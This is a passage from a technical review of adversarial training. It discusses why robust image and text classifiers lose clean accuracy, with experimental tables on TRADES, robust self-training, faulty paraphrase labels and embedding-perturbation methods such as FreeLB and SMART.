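| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
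| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The adversarially trained network correctly classified 93.5% of its training pictures under attack, so it was clearly large enough to fit the attacked training pictures. But it correctly classified fewer than half of the new pictures under attack. On clean pictures, its generalization gap (the difference between training and test accuracy) was 16 points, compared with 6 after ordinary training.

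Robust training made the networks smoother. Yang and colleagues measured how fast a network's outputs can change as its input moves within the attack limit. This rate was 426 for the ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with a weight of 6. Raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 cut the rate from 28 to 13 and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who devised TRADES, clean accuracy fell by about five points over a similar range, so the loss of accuracy that comes with extra smoothness varies with the set-up.

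Researchers have standard ways to narrow wide generalization gaps, which suggests a remedy for the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

| Dataset and training method | Clean accuracy without dropout | Clean accuracy with dropout | Accuracy under attack without dropout | Accuracy under attack with dropout |
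|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.9% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7% | 93.1% | 54.2% | 57.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES (weight 3) | 91.9% | 94.1% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.8% | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% | 85.2% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (weight 3) | 85.6% | 86.4% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

On SVHN, dropout improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and it cut the clean accuracy lost to TRADES from 4.0 points to 2.6. On CIFAR-10, it cut the loss only from 8.3 points to 7.4, and accuracy under attack did not improve for plain adversarial training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results support the claim that poor generalization causes part of the loss, but most of the loss on CIFAR-10 has some other cause or needs a stronger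 remedy.

One possible cause of the loss is too little data. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied how many examples are needed to learn a linear classifier from data on which an accurate and robust one exists. After $n$ examples, a standard method reduces clean error to the order of $1/n$. But for every learning method, there are such data on which the expected robust error is at least of the order of $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so robustness could require much more data.

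The need for extra data disappears when the classes are further apart than robustness to the attack requires. For such classes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a method whose robust error also falls as $1/n$, whatever the number of features. Yang and colleagues measured this much separation between image classes. However, the theorem behind the method requires a flat boundary with room on both sides, which photographs of cats and dogs are unlikely to have.

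### Does more data close the gap?

Two sets of experiments appear to give opposite results on how the amount of training data affects the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, most clearly on MNIST. This advantage shrank as the number of images grew, and on the full datasets adversarial training gave lower clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the loss of clean accuracy was largest with few images and shrank as they added more. Each team interpreted its results as support for its own theory.

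The two studies' results are close with all 50,000 images but differ with less data. Raghunathan and colleagues let the adversary change each pixel value by at most 2/255 and gave equal weight to clean and attacked images. Clean accuracy fell 1.9 points, from 94.6% to 92.7%. Tsipras and colleagues also tried a limit of 2/255, with half of each batch unaltered, and clean accuracy fell 2.1 points, from 92.2% to 90.1%.

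Part of the loss comes from the choice of dataset. The theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues allows variants to help, because its first term is always a benefit. A model trained on a few hundred images of digits gains from learning that small changes to pixels do not matter. Tsipras and colleagues observe that the early advantage was weaker on photographs, and suggest that insensitivity to such changes matters less there.

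The training also differed. In their main experiments, Tsipras and colleagues used a narrower network, trained it only on attacked images, and usually limited attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4/255. The network of Raghunathan and colleagues reached almost 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images, which is the situation their theory describes. They kept to 2/255 because the network could not fit stronger attacks. If the network of Tsipras and colleagues was too small to fit all the attacked images, each additional image would have forced a further compromise in its fit. Its loss of clean accuracy would then grow with the data even if a larger network's loss shrank.

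Raghunathan and colleagues also point to theoretical work by Min, Chen and Karbasi that could explain both results. In that work, the loss against a weak adversary first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, but it remains even with unlimited data if the adversary is strong enough to change the correct answer. Tsipras and colleagues could have observed the growing phase and Raghunathan and colleagues the shrinking one, at different dataset sizes because their attacks and networks differ.

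This reconciliation is plausible but untested, and neither study shows that the loss reaches zero. With the full training set, the robust network of Raghunathan and colleagues still made 36% more errors on clean images than the ordinary one, even though it was trained against attacks only a quarter of the usual size. The gap should also narrow somewhat whatever its cause, because both networks make fewer errors with more data, and two small error rates can differ only slightly.

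### Robust self-training

Labelled images are expensive, but unlabelled ones are plentiful. Robust self-training uses them in two steps.

1. Train a model on the labelled data in the ordinary way and let it label the unlabelled inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
2. Train a second model on both sets of data, with a loss that covers unaltered inputs and their worst variants.

The pseudo-labels keep the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on inputs that actually occur. In the three-feature example, unlabelled inputs show that the second feature varies more than the first. Robust self-training selects, from the weights that fit both the original and the variant, those whose predictions on real inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The first two weights become 0.8 and 0.2 instead of ½ and ½, and clean error falls to 0.2, compared with 1 for ordinary training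 and 1.25 for plain augmentation. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has higher clean error than ordinary training. Robust error also falls to the same level as clean error.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and the usual attack limit of 8/255:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
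|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding the unlabelled images to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and accuracy under attack by 12.7. Both could not have risen if a gain in one always required a loss in the other. But the images also help a model trained without adversarial examples, so the fair comparison is with ordinary self-training, which reached 96.4% clean accuracy. By that standard, the loss in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6, so more than half of it remained.

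The pseudo-labels were essential. A method that applied only a consistency penalty to the unlabelled images reached 83.2% clean accuracy, lower than adversarial training with no unlabelled images.

With weaker attacks, the loss seemed to disappear. Robust self-training reached 95.2% clean accuracy at 2/255 and 95.6% at 1/255, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. The ordinary model was not trained on the same unlabelled images, however, so these comparisons may hide a small loss. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of the picture raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% even without self-training, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Objects in real photographs are often tilted or off-centre, so these variants resemble inputs the model will receive anyway.

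### Larger models and generated images

Researchers have since replaced collected images with generated ones. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe the leading method in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. A diffusion model, a network that learns to produce images by removing noise step by step, generates millions of extra training images. A classifier then trains on them with the TRADES loss. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used 1, 20 or 50 million generated images.

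The recipe targets robust overfitting, an extreme form of the generalization gap in which accuracy under attack on test images starts to fall during adversarial training while the training loss continues to improve. Generated images make it harder for the network to memorize its training set. The diffusion model requires no real images beyond the original dataset, so the improvement does not come from new photographs. This suggests that earlier methods had not extracted all the information in the 50,000 originals.

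Huang and colleagues found that the internal representations a diffusion model forms while removing noise from a picture are varied and partly robust. They added a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked picture toward the diffusion model's representation of the original. This raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, which is further evidence that part of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from the training method.

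*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys how much of the loss remains by comparing the clean accuracy of 186 robust image models, published between 2018 and 2024, with that of ordinary models. The middle column of the table includes only robust models for which Bunzel found a result from an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. The last column compares the ten most robust models on each test with the best ordinary model of any design.

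| Test and attack limit | Average loss, same architecture | Average loss of the ten most robust models, compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

Neither column isolates the accuracy lost by making a model robust. Many robust models had extra or generated training images that the ordinary models of the same architecture lacked, which makes the loss look smaller. The loss looks larger against the best ordinary models because they tend to have stronger designs. The losses on CIFAR-100 fit the limited-data account, since that dataset has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class. But its classes are also harder to tell apart, so the comparison does not show whether limited data is the cause.

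On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network in the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under attack. The most robust model in the survey reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% under a stronger set of attacks. Both accuracies rose, so much of the early loss came from the methods and data of the time. The robust model's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%, and it makes about 13 times as many errors. Smaller ordinary networks of the same general type reach about 96%, which would put the loss nearer two points.

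A few robust models have no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel found two that exceeded their ordinary counterparts by 0.4 points each. One was an ImageNet model, and the other was a CIFAR-10 model trained against a weaker type of attack. The ImageNet reference figures come from older training recipes, so a better-trained ordinary network might still be more accurate than the robust one.

Scale alone may not remove the rest of the loss. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%. The 90% figure must be a projection, since the best model in Bunzel's survey reaches only 75%. Accuracy levels off partly because some of the attacked images in the test are no longer valid examples of their class, and people misclassify them too.

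## The view that faulty training variants cause the loss

The arguments so far assume that every variant's label is correct, but automatic rewording can make a label wrong. On the faulty-variant view, these wrong labels cause the loss of clean accuracy, and better variants would prevent it.

The damage depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. Suppose each training text gets one variant and a tenth of the variants have the wrong label, so that 5% of the enlarged training set is mislabeled. If these errors fall at random, the correct label is still by far the most common for each kind of text, and a model that learns the most common label loses little. But if the generator regularly replaces "pause" with "cancel", the errors are consistent, and a voice assistant trained on them could treat "pause the alarm" and "cancel the alarm" as the same command.

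### How a variant can change the answer

Many supposed synonyms do not fit the sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a large fraction of the words substituted by four widely used methods make the sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. Methods that take synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, ignore which sense of the word the sentence uses. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example in which "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind".

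A fluent paraphrase can slightly change what a question asks. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a language model reworded a question about a person's nationality as one about ethnic background, to which "American" is no longer a clear answer. The question-answering system got 37.0% of the original questions exactly right, but only 27.4% of the paraphrases. When the paraphrasing model was given the correct answer before rewording each question, the system got 36.4% of the paraphrases exactly right. Faulty paraphrases therefore caused most of the apparent lack of robustness.

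Paraphrasing is especially likely to make labels wrong in tasks about pairs of sentences, because the label describes a relation between the two. "A poodle is asleep on the sofa" implies "a poodle is asleep". Rewording the first sentence as "a dog is asleep on the sofa" loses only one detail, but the second sentence no longer follows. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) reports that a manual check of 1,253 augmented pairs from one such task found 218 wrong labels, or 17%. Augmentation raised accuracy on the ordinary test, but the model trained without it did best on an adversarial test designed to expose the effect of such errors.

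Sometimes the label depends on the wording. CoLA, a standard test set, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, so a paraphrase that repairs the grammar changes the correct label. In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (2024), Pecher, Cegin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to keep ungrammatical sentences ungrammatical when rephrasing them, but about 10% of the results were grammatical. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP* (2021) found that most augmentation methods lowered performance on CoLA.

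### How often variants are faulty

Estimates of how often synonym attacks produce faulty examples vary widely. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) combines human judgements with a probability calculation and concludes that 96–99% of the successful adversarial examples from four attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators gave the same sentiment label before and after a synonym swap for 85% of original examples and 71% of examples chosen because the model was vulnerable to the swap.

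These figures measure different things, and preserving meaning is the stricter standard because a review can change its meaning and still be positive. Errors also add up over several swaps. If each swap had an 80% chance of preserving the meaning, five together would preserve it only about a third of the time. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tightened the similarity and grammar requirements of two synonym attacks until they matched human judgement. The attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, so most of the examples the original attacks would supply for training would not have met a human standard.

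Recent checks of paraphrases by language models also disagree. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions for simulated robots and kept only rewordings that a language model judged equivalent. One of the researchers then read 240 of them and judged that 78, or 32%, changed the task. This error rate rests on one person's judgement, and it may have been raised by the selection procedure, which favoured rewordings that differed most from one another.

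Other studies report much lower rates, but most used easier standards. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged 92–98% of paraphrased reasoning traces equivalent to the originals. The robot study shows why a model's approval is weak evidence, and a reasoning trace has no label to preserve. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes changes of meaning as rare in 400 paraphrased questions, but the check compared only the numbers in each pair. Human annotators approved nearly all the question pairs in the study by Faghih and colleagues, but those pairs had already been filtered.

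Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had people assess 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the quality inconsistent. A valid paraphrase had to preserve the meaning, sound natural and make only the requested kind of change, so a failure does not necessarily mean a wrong label. They then tested automatic filters against the human judgements:

| Requested change | Share of accepted paraphrases that people also judged valid |
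|---|---|
| More formal style | 93% |
| Different prepositions | 89% |
| African American English | 83% |
| Synonyms | 67% |
| Active to passive voice, or the reverse | 43% |

### Ways to filter variants

The usual filter scores how similar a paraphrase is to the original and discards pairs below a threshold. Chataigner and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 for one similarity score and found that two other scores hardly separated good paraphrases from bad ones. A high score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved, because a text with one decisive word changed is still very similar to the original. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* describes a filter that requires a similarity of at least 0.80 before a model checks the answer options. For four questions, fewer than five paraphrases passed, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand.

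A person can check the label directly. In *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024), the researchers read each paraphrase beside its original and asked whether the meaning was the same and whether the label still applied. They discussed borderline cases together. Checking by hand is slow, so some methods use a classifier instead.

*FlipDA* (2021) does not assume that a variant keeps the original's label. A classifier trained on the original data scores the generated texts, and the method keeps those with the highest probability for each label, including labels different from the original's. A variant whose label has changed can therefore serve as a useful example of another class. However, the classifier is most confident about texts it already classifies well, so this filter may discard the variants it would learn most from.

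Reusing real texts avoids the problem. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared 11 augmentation methods on seven datasets, including some with very unequal class sizes. One method picks a point between two training texts of the same class in embedding space and adds another copy of the nearest real text from that class. No method based on a language model did significantly better than this one, and on a dataset of 28 emotions its lead reached 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inoshita attributes this to how well the added texts preserve the structure of each class. However, the evidence is correlational, and the language models' tendency to write longer texts was also correlated with lower accuracy.

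### Variants that cross the decision boundary

Much-cited evidence for the faulty-variant view comes from training on successful attacks. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) used SST-2, a set of 67,349 short training texts from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They swapped words in each text until an ordinarily trained BERT model misclassified it, then trained a new model only on the altered texts, with the original labels. The new model fitted nearly all its training data but classified only about 15% of unaltered test texts correctly.

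Their filter undoes the last word swap, so the first model classifies the text correctly again. A model trained only on these filtered texts reached about 93% clean accuracy, the same as a model trained on the original training set.

Nobody checked whether the labels were faulty, so the result is weaker evidence that faulty labels are harmful than it appears. The boundary is the first model's own, and a text can cross it without any change in the correct answer. Guessing would give about 50% on this task, so at 15% the new model had learned nearly the reverse of the right rule. This is probably because the attack puts words that the first model associates with negative reviews into positive ones. A model trained only on such texts learns that those words indicate a positive review, even if a human reader would judge every label correct. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the labels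 instead matched the features that the attack had added, and the network classified ordinary pictures well.

Besides correcting labels, the filter undoes the last swap. This restores the original text if a single swap had fooled the first model, but if it took several, the earlier swaps remain, along with any change of meaning they caused.

The loss nearly vanishes when researchers mix the altered texts with the originals, as they normally do. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 872 texts, with and without adversarial training on embedding perturbations. The last column gives accuracy under TextBugger, an attack that changes words and characters.

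| Variants added to the originals | Embedding perturbations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 92.4% | 38.5% |
| Boundary-crossing | no | 92.2% | 42.0% |
| Last swap undone | no | 92.7% | 44.4% |
| None | yes | 93.4% | 47.4% |
| Boundary-crossing | yes | 90.9% | 51.5% |
| Last swap undone | yes | 92.7% | 53.8% |

Without embedding perturbations, the boundary-crossing variants lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points, or about two texts. On IMDb, a set of longer film reviews, they raised it by 0.2 points. With embedding perturbations, the loss on SST-2 was 2.5 points, roughly the margin of error for two independent tests of this size. The filtered variants gave higher accuracy than the boundary-crossing ones in every comparison in the table, both on clean texts and under attack, which suggests the filter is useful, whatever the reason.

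### Models that ignore changes that matter

Faulty variants can do harm that clean accuracy does not show. A model trained to give the same answer after every small change may also keep its answer when the change should alter it. Chen and colleagues call inputs that expose this failure "obstinate" adversarial examples, and the usual kind "fickle". If $f$ is the model, $O(x)$ the correct label and $x'$ an altered version of an input that the model gets right, then

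$$\text{fickle: } f(x') \ne f(x),\; O(x') = O(x) \qquad\quad \text{obstinate: } f(x') = f(x),\; O(x') \ne O(x)$$

Their fickle attack can replace any number of words with words that have nearby vectors. Their obstinate attack replaces one word with an antonym from WordNet. They used two sentence-pair tasks in which an antonym is likely to change the answer. For the antonym attack on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, they left out pairs in which the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and they attacked only the duplicate pairs.

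They trained models with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with listed synonyms during training, and with A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training. On MNLI the results were as follows, with lower attack success being better:

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
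| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 56.5% | 21.7% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 63.3% | 10.6% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 55.9% | 30.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 56.8% | 19.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 67.2% | 10.0% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 33.0% | 27.5% |

SAFER made both models much less sensitive to synonyms but more likely to overlook antonyms. A2T protected less against synonyms but had little effect on antonyms. On QQP with BERT, it even lowered the antonym attack's success rate from 44.9% to 36.3%, while SAFER raised it to 50.1%. The harm therefore depends on the training method. It also depends on the kind of change, since Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI when the attack added or removed a negation.

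The synonym list may explain part of the effect. Chen and colleagues took their synonyms from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from ordinary text, so the list may contain some antonyms. If it does, SAFER directly trained the models to ignore substitutions of a word with its antonym.

The remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of change. For each input $x$, it makes a synonym variant $x_s$ and an antonym variant $x_a$, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

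$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) - d(x, x_a) + m\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, $m$ is a required margin and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the antonym variant is at least $m$ further from the original than the synonym variant. Training therefore pulls synonym variants towards the original and pushes antonym variants away, an approach known as contrastive learning.

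This cut the success of the antonym attack on MNLI by more than 20 points with almost no change in clean accuracy, but it gave much less protection against synonyms than SAFER did. The training used the same kind of antonym swap as the test, so the models may have learned to react to antonyms in general. That reaction would be wrong when an antonym leaves the answer unchanged, which Chen and colleagues admit sometimes happens.

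Clean accuracy can fail to reveal this problem because an ordinary test set rarely contains two texts that differ only in one decisive word. On QQP, SAFER left BERT's clean accuracy at about 91%, while the antonym attack's success rate rose by five points. Robust accuracy does not reveal the problem either, since it is measured only on changes that are supposed to preserve the label. If the test variants contain the same errors as the training variants, the model is even scored as correct when it ignores a change that should have altered the label.

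Li and colleagues checked for a similar failure in their robot study. Rewording the instruction lowered one robot-control model's success rate by 38 points before the model was trained on paraphrases, but made almost no difference afterwards. The model still depended on its instruction as much as before, which they measured by giving the robot the instruction for another task in the same scene. That changes the instruction much more than substituting one antonym does, so the test could miss the kind of harm found with SAFER.

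### Do faulty labels account for the loss?

If faulty labels were the main cause, datasets with more of them should lose more accuracy. Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset, with up to ten GPT-3.5 paraphrases of each, and repeated every experiment 20 times. Besides CoLA, they used MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same. The table gives BERT's average F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections, on a scale from 0 to 100:

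| Dataset | Share of parameters trained | No paraphrases | One per example | Two per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | all | 62.7 | 63.0 | 62.4 |
| MRPC | about 10% (UniPELT) | 63.8 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| MRPC | about 0.5% (IA3) | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| CoLA | all | 75.1 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| CoLA | about 10% (UniPELT) | 74.9 | 74.7 | 74.2 |
| CoLA | about 0.5% (IA3) | 73.6 | 76.0 | 75.6 |

On MRPC, training with two paraphrases lowered the score of UniPELT, a method that updates only part of the model, by almost four points and raised the spread between runs from 0.8 to 1.0. Pecher and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 sometimes made the two sentences in a pair so different that the label no longer applied, but they did not check the pairs. They also describe UniPELT as the most brittle of their training methods. The same paraphrases had little effect on training the whole model and improved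 the score with IA3, so faulty labels alone cannot explain the fall.

Faulty labels are neither necessary for a loss of clean accuracy nor always enough to cause one. In CoLA, about a tenth of the rewritten ungrammatical sentences had wrong labels, yet adding one paraphrase per example raised the score slightly with full training and by 2.4 points with IA3. Models can evidently tolerate a moderate number of wrong labels when the extra text helps in other ways. The regression example of Raghunathan and colleagues shows that clean error can rise even when every label is correct.

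A direct test would be to correct the labels of a set of variants by hand, leave the texts unchanged and retrain the model. Any recovery in clean accuracy would then be due to the labels. None of these studies ran this test, and their filters change which texts the model sees as well as how many labels are correct.

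## The view that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy on language tasks

On images, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and the three explanations so far all account for that loss. On text, however, several teams have found that language models trained on small adversarial changes to their word vectors often do better on unaltered text. These teams use adversarial training mainly as regularization, meaning a way to keep a model from fitting accidental details of its training examples.

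### Perturbing word vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the method from images to text. Their classifier was a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Let $s$ be the text's word vectors joined into one long list of numbers. The perturbation is

$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p_\theta(y \mid s)$$

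The perturbation $r$ is a single step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct label fastest. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed input $s + r$. A network could make the perturbation harmless by learning very long word vectors, so the method rescales the vectors to a fixed spread.

They also tried "virtual" adversarial training, which applies a consistency penalty to the perturbed text. This let them add 50,000 unlabelled film reviews. Clean accuracy on IMDb's 25,000 test reviews was as follows:

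| Training | Reviews perturbed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 92.6% |
| Random noise | labelled | 92.8% |
| Random noise | labelled and unlabelled | 93.2% |
| Adversarial | labelled | 93.8% |
| Virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 94.1% |

The gains of 1.2 and 1.5 points are well above the sampling error of about 0.4 points for a difference on a test of this size. Random noise helped less, so the direction of the perturbation matters. Adversarial training also raised clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points on product reviews, news articles and Wikipedia pages.

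Results were mixed on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film-review snippets. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 83.2%, but virtual adversarial training alone lowered it to 80.9%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on millions of unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones, so the network learned to favour consistent predictions over correct ones.

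They did not intend the method as a defence, since an attacker who can only supply text cannot alter the vectors directly.

### How FreeLB works

Researchers first train models such as BERT on a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tune them on labelled examples of one task. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) added embedding perturbations to fine-tuning.

Each step of a gradient search needs a full pass through the network and back. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the perturbation also gives the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. The usual method discards these parameter gradients until the search ends, whereas FreeLB keeps them all:

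1. Convert a batch of texts into word vectors $X$ and add a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. Run the model on the perturbed vectors, and compute the gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters and the perturbation.
3. Divide the parameter gradient by $K$, the planned number of passes, and add it to a running total. Leave the parameters unchanged.
4. Move the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ along its own gradient. If its length now exceeds $\epsilon$, shrink it back to $\epsilon$.
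5. After $K$ passes through steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the total.

The procedure approximately minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t}\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of perturbations that the search can reach in $t$ steps without exceeding $\epsilon$. The single update therefore averages over $K$ perturbed copies of each text, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. This gives the method its name, short for "Free Large-Batch". The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses only the last and most damaging copy.

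An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, changed the parameters after every step, so each perturbation targeted a slightly outdated model. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed during the search. For the same reason, when used with dropout, it switches off the same units in all $K$ passes. Keeping dropout fixed in this way raised median accuracy on RTE, a small natural language inference dataset, from 87.1% to 88.1%.

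### Penalising a change in output

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used embedding perturbations in a different loss:

$$L(\theta) = \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The second term is a consistency penalty like the one in TRADES, with $x$ standing for the word vectors. FreeLB searches for the perturbation that makes the correct label least likely and trains the model to still give that label. SMART searches for the perturbation that changes the model's output most and penalises the change, whether or not the original output was right.

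SMART's second component penalises updates that move the model's outputs far from those of its recent versions. With both components, the accuracy of BERT-base (the smaller standard version of BERT) rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, which has about 160 times as many training examples.

Jiang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the adversarial penalty, RTE accuracy was still 70.8%, so the limit on updates alone gave nearly the whole gain. On MNLI, removing the penalty lowered accuracy to 84.8%, which erased most of the gain over ordinary training. Any measure that restrains fine-tuning might therefore have produced much of the large improvement on RTE, the small task.

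### How large FreeLB's gains are

GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks with a combined score. FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on the GLUE test sets from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a bigger and more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa scores come from ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. BERT-base's results on seven of the tasks were:

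| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.6 | 85.7 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation score from −100 to 100. The two largest gains came on small tasks, but MRPC is also small and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. That fall may be due to chance, because MRPC has only 1,725 test pairs and the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 2.4 points.

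The test results have no measure of variation between training runs. For that, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times with different random starts and scored it on the development sets, which are held-out examples with public labels:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning, median (standard deviation) | FreeLB, median (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.6 (1.7) | 88.1 (1.2) |
| CoLA | 67.6 (1.3) | 71.1 (0.9) |
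| MRPC | 90.7 (0.5) | 91.4 (0.7) |
| SST-2 | 96.6 (0.3) | 96.8 (0.2) |

Only the gain on CoLA is clearly larger than the variation between runs. RTE's development set has fewer than 300 pairs, so a gain of 2.5 points means about seven more pairs classified correctly. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, FreeLB gained 1.2 points on the development set, but on the test set it scored 72.2%, compared with a published 72.1% for ordinary RoBERTa.

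Most of these differences are too small to establish individually. But nearly all of them are positive, which would be unlikely if embedding perturbations reduced clean accuracy as image perturbations do.

### Why a small perturbation may help

BERT-base has 110 million parameters, and RTE has 2,500 training examples. Many parameter settings fit those examples, including some whose answers change abruptly just beside a training text. Adversarial training favours the smoother settings. If the perturbation is small enough for the loss to change almost linearly, then

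$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|$$

The second term is large when tiny changes in the word vectors would change the loss sharply. Minimising the sum therefore makes the model less sensitive to such changes around each training text.

The same approximation explains why random noise is a weaker regularizer. Noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so its first-order effect averages out. Noise also moves the input very little along the gradient. In the experiments of Miyato and colleagues, an average IMDb review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, or about 61,000 numbers in all. A random step in that many dimensions typically moves only $1/\sqrt{61{,}000}$, or 0.4%, of its length along the gradient.

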